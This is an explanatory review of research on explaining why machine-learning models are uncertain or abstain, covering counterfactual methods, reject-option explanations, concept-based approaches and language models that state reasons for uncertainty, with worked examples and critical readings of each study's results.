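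The sum that the search minimises is

L(z) = H(y | x) + λₓ‖x − x₀‖₁ + λ_y d(f(x), f(x₀))

where x is the input decoded from z. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer y, such as the entropy, or only its aleatoric or epistemic part. The second adds up the absolute changes in all the features, which favours changing only a few. The third measures how far the prediction f(x) has moved from the original prediction f(x₀). Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to zero in their main experiments, so the counterfactual could belong to a different class from the original.

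The weight λₓ determines how large a change the search will accept. Suppose one candidate has an entropy of 0.4 bits and a total change of 1, and a second has an entropy of 0.1 bits and a total change of 3. If λₓ is 0.1, the sums are 0.5 and 0.4, so the search selects the second candidate. If λₓ is 0.2, the sums are 0.6 and 0.7, so it selects the first. The developer's choice of weight can therefore change which features appear in the explanation.

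Users see only the most important differences. For tabular data, the researchers highlight a numerical feature if it has moved by at least 15 percentile points, and a categorical feature if it has changed at all. For images, they square the pixel differences and keep the sign, which makes small reconstruction errors less visible.

These errors can still mislead if the autoencoder is too small, because it then smooths away unusual details before the search begins. The highlighted differences show what the autoencoder could not reproduce. A developer can check for this by encoding and decoding the original input without any search. If that alone removes much of the uncertainty, the explanation is unreliable.

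More than one change to an input can often make the model sure, and starting the search from slightly different points can find several. *δ-CLUE* (2021) collects a varied set of changes within a fixed distance of the original input in the latent space. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a way to summarise the changes for many uncertain inputs.

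To test whether the changes remove real ambiguity, Antorán and colleagues trained another generative model and treated it as the true source of the data. This let them compute how uncertain the right answer was before and after each change. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on how much uncertainty it removed and how little it altered the input. On digits, counterfactual CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, while another method, which replaces selected features with their expected values, scored 0.38 and 0.50. On law school data with only four features, the other method did better, scoring 0.36 and 0.51 to CLUE's 0.52 and 0.64. Searching a latent space seems to help most when the input has many features.

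### The user study of counterfactual CLUE

Antorán and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people predict when a model will be unsure. In each of 18 questions, participants saw one case the model was unsure about and one it was sure about, and had to say whether it would be sure about a third. Half the questions were about law students' grades and half about whether defendants would reoffend. There were four groups of ten graduate students in machine learning, and the groups differed only in where the sure case came from.

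| Source of the sure case | Correct overall | Correct when the model was sure | Correct when it was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Another person's choice | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random choice | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| One step along the gradient | 53% | 21% | 93% |

All of the advantage over random choice came from cases the model was sure about. The other groups usually expected the model to be uncertain about these cases and did worse than chance. The study design probably encouraged this, because a pilot participant had matched every test case with a similar uncertain one. Counterfactual CLUE seems to have helped people see which of the remaining differences mattered.

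The result supports the premise that people can understand such explanations, at least if they have studied machine learning. It doesn't show that the explanations improve decisions. The participants had to predict whether the model would be unsure, but a working system could display its uncertainty directly.

The benefit was also smaller in a harder test. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Antorán and colleagues showed people four to six examples at once, with or without counterfactuals for the uncertain ones. With counterfactuals, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among students and from 54% to 59% among people recruited online. For a third test, the researchers used images of digits and removed from the training data most sevens with a dash through the stem and most fours with a closed top. Accuracy rose from 67% to 88%, but each group had only five students. The model's uncertainty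 also came from a single visible feature, which is presumably easier to recognise than a combination of numbers in a table.

### Counterfactuals that keep the prediction

A counterfactual that changes the predicted class can confuse someone who only wants to know why the model isn't more confident. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) therefore look for the smallest change to the input that moves the confidence above or below a chosen level without changing the predicted class. They define confidence as the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give a confidence of 0.5.

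In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the model would make the same prediction, but with 30.1% confidence. The researchers present such changes as a table of examples or as a graph of how confidence varies with one feature.

They tested both formats in two studies with 90 people each, one on predicting income and the other on predicting whether employees would leave a company. In each study, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation. Participants answered ten questions on which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and saying there was not enough information scored zero. Participants then rated their trust in the model.

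Both formats improved scores and raised trust in both studies. The earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), gives effect sizes on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups. The effects on understanding were 0.41 for tables and 0.62 for graphs in the income study, and 0.85 and 0.87 in the employee study. The effects on trust were smaller, between 0.21 and 0.51. Understanding did not differ significantly between tables and graphs. Graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than tables, but only in the income study.

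The comparison favored the explanations because the control group had no information about the model's confidence, while the other participants saw how it varied with exactly the features that differed between the three people. A group that saw only confidence scores would have shown what the explanations add to the scores.

The participants' written reasons show what they misunderstood. In the employee study, some categories, such as job levels, appeared as numbers. People who saw tables often assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number, and this assumption accounted for 39 of their 41 classified errors about categories. Others missed a real trend. One participant saw an example with a daily pay rate of 400 and high confidence that the employee would leave, and had to choose among rates of 200, 201 and 247. They chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although confidence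 was higher at lower rates.

Higher trust isn't necessarily good, because the questionnaire measured people's overall trust in the model, not whether they trusted it more when it was right. If the explanations raise trust just as much when the model is wrong, they could increase over-reliance. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to later work.

### Explaining why a system abstains

A person who receives a case from an AI may want to know why the system didn't answer. Classifiers with a reject option abstain when their certainty is below a threshold, as in Chow's rule, and several methods explain that refusal directly.

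Suppose a clinic's software adds up points for three measurements. It diagnoses pneumonia at 3 points or more, rules it out at −3 or less, and abstains in between.

| Measurement | Possible values | Possible points | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 36 to 40 °C | −4 to +4 | 38 °C | 0 |
| Blood marker of inflammation | 0 to 120 mg/L | −3 to +3 | 80 mg/L | +1 |
| Age | 20 to 100 | −1 to +1 | 60 | 0 |

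The total is 1 point, so the software abstains. Four methods could explain this as follows:

| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual of rejection | At 39 °C, the software would have diagnosed pneumonia. |
| Local surrogate model | For similar patients, the software abstains below about 39 °C. |
| "Even if" explanation | The software would have abstained even if the patient had been 90. |
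| Smallest sufficient set | With this temperature and blood marker, the software abstains at any age. |

The counterfactual is the smallest change that would end the abstention, in this case a temperature one degree higher. That adds the two missing points and uses a quarter of the temperature range, while the blood marker would have to rise by 40 mg/L, a third of its range. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) developed this method for classifiers that compare each case with typical examples of each class. Such classifiers can abstain because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. In cancer screening, the explanation might show an unusual combination of blood values.

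The researchers tested whether the explanations identify a known cause of uncertainty. They added noise to 30% of the features and selected the cases where this made the classifier abstain. The explanations included 96% to 100% of the noisy features for one measure of certainty, but only 45% to 72% when certainty was the distance to the decision boundary. A third measure gave 75% to 100%, but its counterfactuals for a wine dataset changed nearly all 13 features, so they would have included most of the noisy ones whether or not those caused the uncertainty.

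The pneumonia example shows how the smallest change can miss the cause of the uncertainty. Suppose the blood marker is really 120 mg/L and a laboratory error lowered the reading to 80. The correct value would give 3 points and a diagnosis. But the counterfactual still changes temperature, because temperature has the most points across its range and so needs the smallest change. The same would be true for almost every patient on whom the software abstains, whatever the reason.

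A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the system around one case. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022) create many slightly altered copies of the case, record which ones the system abstains on, and fit a small decision tree to the results. This method uses only the system's outputs, so it works with any model. But the tree is an approximation and can be wrong. The rule in the table implies that the software abstains on a 60-year-old with a temperature of 38.7 °C and a blood marker of 100 mg/L, when in fact this patient scores 3.4 and gets a diagnosis.

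Such errors can be severe. Across twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, the tree reproduced the abstention it was supposed to explain in 31% to 100% of cases. Its most important features included 18% to 58% of the features the researchers had disturbed. Before showing such an explanation, a system should at least check that the tree also abstains on the case.

"Even if" explanations describe a change that would not help. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) classifies them as a type of counterfactual that psychologists have studied more than AI researchers have. *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) applies them to abstention by looking for a large change in few features after which the system still abstains and is no less certain than before. In the example, an age of 90 would add only 0.75 points.

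This can save effort by showing which information isn't worth checking. But Artelt and Hammer warn that it could persuade people to accept a refusal they could have changed. In their tests, the explanations included 8% to 21% of the disturbed features. A low share is desirable because the explanations should name irrelevant features, but each explanation changed only about one feature, so it could hardly have included many of them. The method also doesn't guarantee that the altered case is realistic.

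The fourth method finds the smallest set of features whose values guarantee abstention, whatever the other values are. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, compute this set exactly for linear models like the points system. For each set of features, they hold those features at their actual values and work out the lowest and highest scores the rest could produce. If only temperature is fixed, the score can range from −4 to +4, so a decision is possible. If temperature and the blood marker are fixed, the score stays between 0 and 2, so the software must abstain. An optimisation program finds the smallest set that keeps the score between the thresholds.

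The guarantee makes an explanation faithful but can also make it long. On a breast cancer dataset, two of 30 features were enough. On a diabetes dataset the explanation needed all eight features, and for images of the digits 3 and 8 it needed an average of 533 of the 784 pixels. A doctor learns very little from being told that all eight measurements together caused the abstention. Anchors, an older method based on sampling, used about two features on a spam dataset where the guaranteed explanation needed 44, but its rules may not hold in every case.

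None of these papers tested the explanations on people. Artelt and his co-authors call for user studies in all three of theirs.

### Impossible changes and changes to the truth

A change can make the model sure and still be useless. Antorán and colleagues point out that it is little use telling people they would have got a loan at age −10. A generative model should rule out that age because no real applicant has it. But it only makes the altered case realistic for someone, and this applicant may never be able to get there.

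One of their examples shows the difference. The model is uncertain whether a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one earlier conviction will reoffend. It becomes certain if the charge is a misdemeanour and there is no earlier conviction, or if the defendant is a man between 25 and 45. The court can't make either change, but a developer could use the second one as a reason to check whether the training data include enough older women with felony charges. If the data do, the outcomes for such women may vary, in which case more data would not remove the uncertainty.

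Other changes are possible but would alter the right answer. Suppose a faint lesion makes the model unsure about an X-ray, and the search erases it, producing an image of a healthy chest. This suggests that the lesion caused the uncertainty, which could help a radiologist decide where to look. But it is not evidence that the patient is healthy, because the search could just as well have made the model sure by making the lesion more distinct. In the digit experiments, counterfactuals for the same image often became different digits.

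The class of the counterfactual can occasionally be informative. When Antorán and colleagues applied a moderate penalty for changing the prediction, the counterfactuals of uncertain digits had the correct class more often than the original predictions did. They saw no such effect on their other datasets.

Acting on a counterfactual can even do harm. In the pneumonia example, a temperature of 36 °C would lower the score to −3, and the software would rule out the disease. A drug that reduces fever could lower the temperature without treating the infection, and the software might then rule out pneumonia with high confidence in a patient who still has it. Loans are different, because an applicant who pays off a debt may become a safer borrower, and the bank's decision should reflect that.

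Repeating a measurement is useful when the recorded value may be wrong. The counterfactual shows which result would settle the case, but not how likely that result is. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.2 °C, a second reading will almost certainly not be 39 °C, and the software will abstain again. If the patient had just had a cold drink, a second reading is more worthwhile. Likewise, retaking a blurry X-ray gives a better picture of the same patient, but erasing a lesion from the image changes which patient it describes.

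The search can also change only features the model already uses, so searching over the pixels of an X-ray cannot show whether a blood test would help.

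## Explaining uncertainty through concepts

A map of uncertain pixels can show a radiologist where the model is uncertain without showing why. If the map highlights the lower left corner of an X-ray, the cause could be blur, an overlapping rib or a faint lesion, and she would respond differently to each.

A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as "wing colour" in a photograph of a bird or "blurred edge" in an X-ray. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a white wolf that a classifier labelled as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The main concepts behind the prediction were a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty were a wolf's head, fur and legs. A pixel map could have highlighted much the same parts of the animal for both the prediction and the uncertainty.

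Concepts can also explain uncertainty across a whole data set. For example, it is easy to count how many of the uncertain photographs are blurred. Averaging the pixel maps of 1,000 photographs, by contrast, would be meaningless, because the same pixel shows something different in each.

Researchers either look for concepts in the internal activity of a trained network or build a model that has to predict named concepts before it predicts the label.

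### Concepts inside a trained network

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers usually find a concept in them by computing a concept activation vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. For the concept "striped", they collect images of striped things and a random sample of other images, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The vector points towards the striped side of the classifier's boundary. Researchers can then test whether moving an image's activations in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

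A different random sample gives a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that doubling the number of random examples roughly halves the variance of the vector, and found the same pattern in experiments on images, tables and text. But a popular summary of the results, the share of a class's images for which the concept raises the score, can stay unstable however large the sample is. Suppose that "striped" clearly raises the score for 60 of 100 zebra photographs, clearly lowers it for 20, and has almost no effect on the other 20. A tiny shift in the vector can then move the share anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the share over several random samples.

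Roberts and colleagues avoid this source of variation because their method needs no random comparison images. It doesn't need labelled concepts either. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of images with Monte Carlo dropout, and compute an uncertainty score for each image.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for certain and one for uncertain images. This gives each image a probability of belonging to the uncertain group.
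3. Cut the images in each group into patches, and find a small set of activation patterns that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every patch. Each pattern is a concept.
4. Vary the amount of each concept in an image and measure how much the probability from step 2 changes. This is the concept's importance for that image, and its average over the uncertain group is its importance for the data set.

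The third step uses non-negative matrix factorisation. Suppose a patch has activations of 8, 3 and 5, and two of the patterns are (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). Twice the first pattern plus the second gives exactly the patch's activations. The algorithm does not label the patterns, so someone has to look at the patches where a pattern is strongest and decide whether it represents fur, blur or nothing recognisable. The patterns also depend on patch size and on how many concepts the researchers ask for.

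Roberts and colleagues first tested whether the concepts help choose which images a classifier should decline. Each of 20 runs used 1,000 images, 40% of them from outside the classifier's training data. Their best strategy combined the uncertainty score with the concepts and rejected all images whose strongest concept came from the uncertain group before rejecting any others. Averaged over all rejection rates, the classifier was more accurate on the remaining images with this strategy than with entropy alone. A strategy that used only the concepts did better than entropy at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

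The gain came from recognising the unfamiliar images, so a system that rarely receives them might benefit much less. The researchers also extracted the concepts from the same 1,000 images they were sorting, whereas a live system would have to extract them from earlier cases.

The second test was about choosing images to add to the training data. A classifier for ten breeds of dog received 1,000 photographs of dogs, a tenth of them spoiled by blur or other noise, and 150 photographs of other things. Both the spoiled and the unfamiliar images can make the classifier uncertain, but only training on the unfamiliar ones can improve it. Roberts and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 100 on how well it kept the spoiled images out of its recommendations. Entropy averaged 79.9 over six kinds of noise, while filtering by the amount of noise concepts in each image averaged 88.4.

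This requires someone to recognise which concepts represent noise, and in the experiment another classifier did this instead of a person. The score also measures the quality of the selection, not the model's accuracy after retraining on it.

Filtering by the concepts' importance to the uncertainty, rather than by their amount, scored only 86.1, so detecting the noise was more useful than estimating how much uncertainty it caused. The researchers suspect this is because changing one concept in a very uncertain image hardly affects its uncertainty score, a problem similar to the zero gradient at maximum entropy.

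In the third test, Roberts and colleagues did change a model. They had trained a language model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and examined the texts it labelled "physician". The most important concept in the uncertain texts responded to female pronouns, and also to phrases such as "sleep medicine specialist". Removing this concept changed the prediction for many professors and chiropractors whom the model had mislabelled as physicians. A measure of gender bias improved by 0.0027, compared with the 0.0069 improvement that would have come from correcting every false "physician" label.

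The explanation led to a real, if small, improvement. But the concept's correlation with gender was only 0.3, so gender accounts for about 9% of its variation. A developer who named it "gender" would overlook most of what it contains.

### Models that predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model avoids the naming problem by starting from a list of named concepts. It first estimates the probability that each concept is present, and then a second, usually simple component predicts the label from these probabilities. If a person sees that a concept is wrong, they can correct it and the model will recalculate the label. The main drawback is that someone has to label every concept in every training example.

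Since the label depends only on the concepts, it should be possible to trace uncertainty about the label to particular concepts. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, do this with a prototype for each class, which is a list of the concepts that a typical member has (1) or lacks (0). The model chooses the class whose prototype is closest to the predicted concepts. The distance is the sum of the mismatches, and each mismatch is that concept's share of the uncertainty. In their example there are eight concepts:

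| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted probability | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Concept 7 has the largest share, because members of the class lack it and the model gives it a probability of 0.5.

However, the concept with the largest share isn't always the one to check. Suppose a rival class has the same prototype except that it lacks concept 1. Its distance is 1.8, because the mismatch on concept 1 is 0.7 instead of 0.3. Both classes lack concept 7, so checking it would change both distances equally. If concept 1 turned out to be absent, the distance would be 2.1 for the original class and 1.1 for the rival, making the rival the closer match. The shares explain why the image is unusual for its class,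 but not why the model might have chosen the wrong class.

The distance also determines when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues measure how far held-out images are from the prototype of their correct class, and set the limit at the distance that 95% of them fall within. For a new image, the model lists every class within that limit. The image is ambiguous if the model lists several classes, but if it lists none, the image resembles no known class and the model abstains. With a limit of 1.2, it would abstain on the image in the table.

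On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the method abstained on 53.3% of the test images, compared with 29.5% when the second component was a logistic regression. In theory, the list should include the correct species for at least 95% of images. But the list is empty when the method abstains, so it included the correct species for at most 46.7%. The theory assumes that the held-out and new images are alike, and the researchers note that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training. On images of skin lesions, the model never abstained, but it listed an average of 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses, which would not help a doctor much.

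An explanation can be unfaithful even when its arithmetic is correct, if a concept's probability contains information about something else. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) studied this problem, known as leakage, using pictures of invented robots for which every concept and the labelling rule were known. When a program had labelled the concepts in the training data, replacing all of one model's predicted concepts with the true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own probabilities to 0 or 1 lowered it by a similar amount, although rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present. The model must have been using information in the exact probabilities. If an explanation attributes such a model's uncertainty to "round hands", the actual cause may be unrelated to hands.

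The list can also lack a concept that matters. In another experiment, the training images contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and the list of concepts covered only those six. For robots with one of the other four shapes, the model was right 77% of the time even after the researchers corrected every concept, compared with 92% for the rest. Explanations could include only the listed concepts, so users could not learn from them that a robot had unfamiliar feet.

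### CREDENCE and its routing rule

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model that chooses an action according to the type of uncertainty. For example, a model might be unsure about the service in a restaurant review that describes the waiter as "efficient, I suppose", either because it has seen few such phrases or because the reviewer was ambivalent.

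CREDENCE predicts each concept with five small components that share one language model but differ in their settings. The lowest and highest of the five predictions form an interval. If the predicted probabilities of good service are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8. The variance of the five predictions, 0.02 here, measures epistemic uncertainty.

The intervals for the concept probabilities give an interval for the label's score. Suppose the score for "positive review" is twice the probability of good service minus the probability of a noisy room. If the probability of good service is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the probability of a noisy room is between 0.1 and 0.3, the score is between 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 and 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5.

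A separate component estimates the aleatoric part. It is trained to predict whether human annotators will disagree about the concept or be unable to judge it. The usual split of entropy instead computes both parts from the same set of predictions.

To route a case, CREDENCE averages each type of uncertainty over all concepts and compares each average with the median for the data set. The accuracies below are for CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with concepts for food, service, ambiance and noise.

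| Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty | Action | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

The model is more accurate on the cases it sends to people than on those it handles alone, where it gets more than one in five wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people should still check the cases they are sent, because readers may legitimately disagree about them. One example is the one-word review "Disappointing.", which the model correctly labels as negative. Such disagreement may be a good reason to involve people if the purpose is to record a range of opinions, but if it is to reduce errors, the rule sends them the cases the model is less likely to get wrong.

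Collecting training data also differs from the other three actions. It may improve the model later, but someone still has to label the current review. Because the thresholds are medians, half of all cases count as having high epistemic uncertainty no matter how good the model becomes.

The researchers tested whether the two measures capture what they are meant to, using CEBaB and three other data sets on film reviews, emotions and hate speech. In the best version for each data set, epistemic uncertainty correlated with errors at 0.30 for restaurant reviews and 0.36 for film reviews, but only about 0.10 for emotions. This supports the premise that uncertainty is higher where the model errs, though only weakly for emotions.

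Aleatoric uncertainty did much better on CEBaB, where CREDENCE's estimates correlated at up to 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best competing method reached 0.356, but CREDENCE had learned from those answers, and without the component that learns from them, its correlation was also 0.356. An alternative training method for datasets without such answers reached 0.523.

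An "unknown" label in CEBaB often seems to reflect missing information rather than ambiguity. Annotators gave this answer for about 76% of the noise labels, presumably because most diners don't write about noise. Reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others. A person who reads "Been there many times." can't tell how noisy the restaurant was either. Only the writer can, so this is closer to underspecification, and asking the writer to clarify would be better than sending the case to a human reviewer.

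Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the most uncertain concepts with their true values. They report that choosing concepts by aleatoric uncertainty raised accuracy by 18.7 points on CEBaB and 19.1 on the film reviews, while choosing by epistemic uncertainty raised it by 6.4 and 2.1 points. These figures are hard to accept. Accuracy on the film reviews was already between 88.6% and 91.2%, so a rise of 19.1 points would take it above 100%. The test replaced the five most uncertain concepts, but CEBaB has only four, so both methods should have replaced all of them.

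Nobody used the system's output in any of these tests. The corrections came from the data sets' labels, and no one reviewed the cases marked for review.

### Handing over a single concept

Sending a person the whole case can be wasteful if the model is unsure about only one or two concepts. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proposes having an expert confirm selected concepts when the model abstains. In its example, the model abstains because it estimates a 62% probability of melanoma and needs 90% to give an answer. An expert can then confirm whether features such as irregular blood vessels are present. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures uncertainty by how much the models in a varied set disagree. In a test on recognising beavers, this method needed fewer questions and abstained less often.

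Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much work such questions save, using pictures of completed Sudoku grids. The concepts are the 27 rules that each row, column and block must contain every digit once, and a grid is valid only if it satisfies all of them. The model had to be right on 99% of the grids it answered. With blurry pictures, a standard concept bottleneck model answered 58.8% of the grids without help. This rose to 70.6% with questions about up to three rules per grid, and to 88.5% with no limit. After subtracting the effort of answering the questions, the work saved was 66.6% in both cases, so allowing more than three questions per grid saved no additional work.

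With so many concepts, small errors add up. If the model has a 1% chance of misjudging each rule, independently of the others, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of grids. At 3%, it does so on 56%.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model which concepts to defer to a person. They apply the learning-to-defer rule separately to each concept and to the final label, with a penalty for each deferral. For example, the model might defer to a person on the shape of a bird's bill, but not on the bird's back if leaves hide it from both the person and the model.

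Handing over a concept is closer to clarification than to deferral, because the model still predicts the label. Pugnana and colleagues proved that their training method in principle leads to the best policy if the components for different concepts share no adjustable parameters. They meet this condition by first training a shared network to process the images and then freezing it.

They tested the model on three data sets:

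- **Synthetic data.** The researchers simulated people who were always right. As the fee rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the share of labels that the model predicted itself rose from about 30% to 83%.
- **CIFAR-10H.** This set contains 10,000 small photographs with labels from real people. The researchers added concepts and assumed that people would always judge them correctly. With no fee, the system was right on 98.4% of images when it could hand over both concepts and labels, on 91.9% when it could hand over only labels, and on 90.7% when it could hand over only concepts. Part of the reason is that the concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat.
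- **CUB.** The model used 112 concepts. The researchers generated fallible answers about them from how confident the original annotators had been, but assumed perfect answers about the species. Being able to hand over concepts then made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

The CUB result matters most for explanation because it was the only test with real photographs in which people could be wrong about the concepts. The list of concepts that the model hands over to people also shows which concepts it was uncertain about. On CUB, providing this explanation neither reduced nor improved accuracy.

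A photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow illustrates this kind of explanation. The model handed over five of the 112 concepts. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible, and its bill was not clearly cone-shaped. The model would have named the wrong species on its own, but it identified the bird correctly with the simulated answers, even though some of them were wrong.

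The list shows which concepts were doubtful but not why. Pugnana and colleagues could see the grass, but it was not in the model's output. The model then predicted the species itself, so the example shows how to explain a request for help with concepts, not the deferral of a whole case. As with CREDENCE, no one answered a question from the system or used its explanation.

### When people are unsure about concepts

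A person asked about a concept may be unsure too. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For 28 properties, such as wing colour and bill shape, the participants chose the plausible options and gave each a probability. About half the photographs were ones that several concept-based models had got wrong.

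Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, though partly because they correctly gave many rare options, such as purple, a probability of zero. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. When the researchers used these answers to correct a model's concepts, some corrections changed the model's prediction from a wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse.

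How a system records a person's uncertainty also affects the result. CUB's original annotators could mark an answer only as a guess, probable or definite. Collins and colleagues found that the model's accuracy could change greatly with the probability they substituted for "probable". A single mark also doesn't show which options the person was unsure about. Someone may be certain that a bill isn't rounded but unable to choose between "dagger" and "pointed". Treating such people as unsure about every shape made their corrections less useful. Training a model on uncertain concept labels helped it handle uncertain answers, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

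Skirzyński and colleagues show that asking a fallible person more questions can make the result worse. For each robot, they corrected the concepts a model was uncertain about, using either the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall.

| Concepts corrected per robot | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
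|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when answering only one question, which was whether a robot had knees. The model could detect knees no better than chance, so answers that were right 80% of the time were a large improvement. For concepts that the model already detected well, the expert's answers were presumably worse than the model's.

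The language model was as accurate as the expert on average, but its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped the model's and the expert's answers about knees, the gains swapped too. To decide whom to ask about a concept, a system therefore needs each person's accuracy on that concept, since overall accuracy could lead it to ask the wrong person.

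## Language models that state why they are unsure

A concept bottleneck model can explain its uncertainty only with the concepts on its list, but a language model can explain it in ordinary sentences. Suppose a language model checks the claim that vitamin D prevents colds against two studies, one that found fewer colds and one that found no difference. It could express its uncertainty with a number, such as "I am 60% sure that the claim is true", or with a hedging phrase, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". It could also give a reason, for example that the two studies disagree.

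A hedge explains a model's uncertainty only if it includes a reason. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The first points to an ambiguity that the user could resolve, and the second to a gap in the model's knowledge that a search might fill.

### How fact-checking CLUE works

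Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed fact-checking CLUE, which looks for agreements and conflicts in the evidence and has the model explain its uncertainty in terms of them. The input is a claim with two or three passages of evidence, and the model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The method has four steps:

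1. Compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 1.36 bits, and the most that three verdicts allow is 1.58.
2. For each pair of texts, look up the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. The weights come from the part of the last layer that matters most to the verdict. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked words into pairs of phrases, one from each text, such as "prevents colds" and "no difference".
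3. Have GPT-4o label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Put the three most strongly linked pairs into the prompt, and ask the model to give its verdict and explain how these pairs affect its certainty.

An optional addition, attention steering, makes the model give more weight to the chosen phrases while it writes. It multiplies the attention weights of all words outside those phrases by 0.01 in 100 of the model's attention heads, the components that compute these weights.

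The method does not use the entropy from the first step to choose the pairs. It selects phrases that matter to the verdict, as a prediction explanation would, then asks the model to present them as reasons for its uncertainty. But evidence that matters to an answer can also reduce uncertainty, as the fever did in the pneumonia example. A different model, GPT-4o, labels the pairs, so two phrases it labels as conflicting may not have had that effect on the model that gave the verdict. Sun and colleagues found that the explanations were only slightly worse when an open model did the labelling.

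### Testing the explanations against plain prompting

Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Gemma 2 9B on 600 claims each from the data sets HealthVer, which contains health claims, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking. For comparison, they also used a plain prompt with three examples and an instruction to point out the conflicting or supporting passages behind the model's uncertainty.

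To measure faithfulness, the researchers inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and recorded how much the entropy changed, in either direction. The score is the correlation between the size of this change and whether the explanation mentions the new word. Suppose four insertions change the entropy by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 bits. The explanations score 0.95 if they mention only the first two words, −0.95 if they mention only the last two, and 0 if they mention only the first and the last.

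| Model | Data set | Plain prompt | Fact-checking CLUE | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 13B | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 13B | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered least. Fact-checking CLUE reversed this, and four of the six scores with steering were statistically significant. But the highest correlation in the table, 0.102, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. The test may be part of the reason, since even a good explanation would rarely need to mention a random adverb. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so it can't detect when an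 explanation attributes uncertainty to a phrase that actually reduced it.

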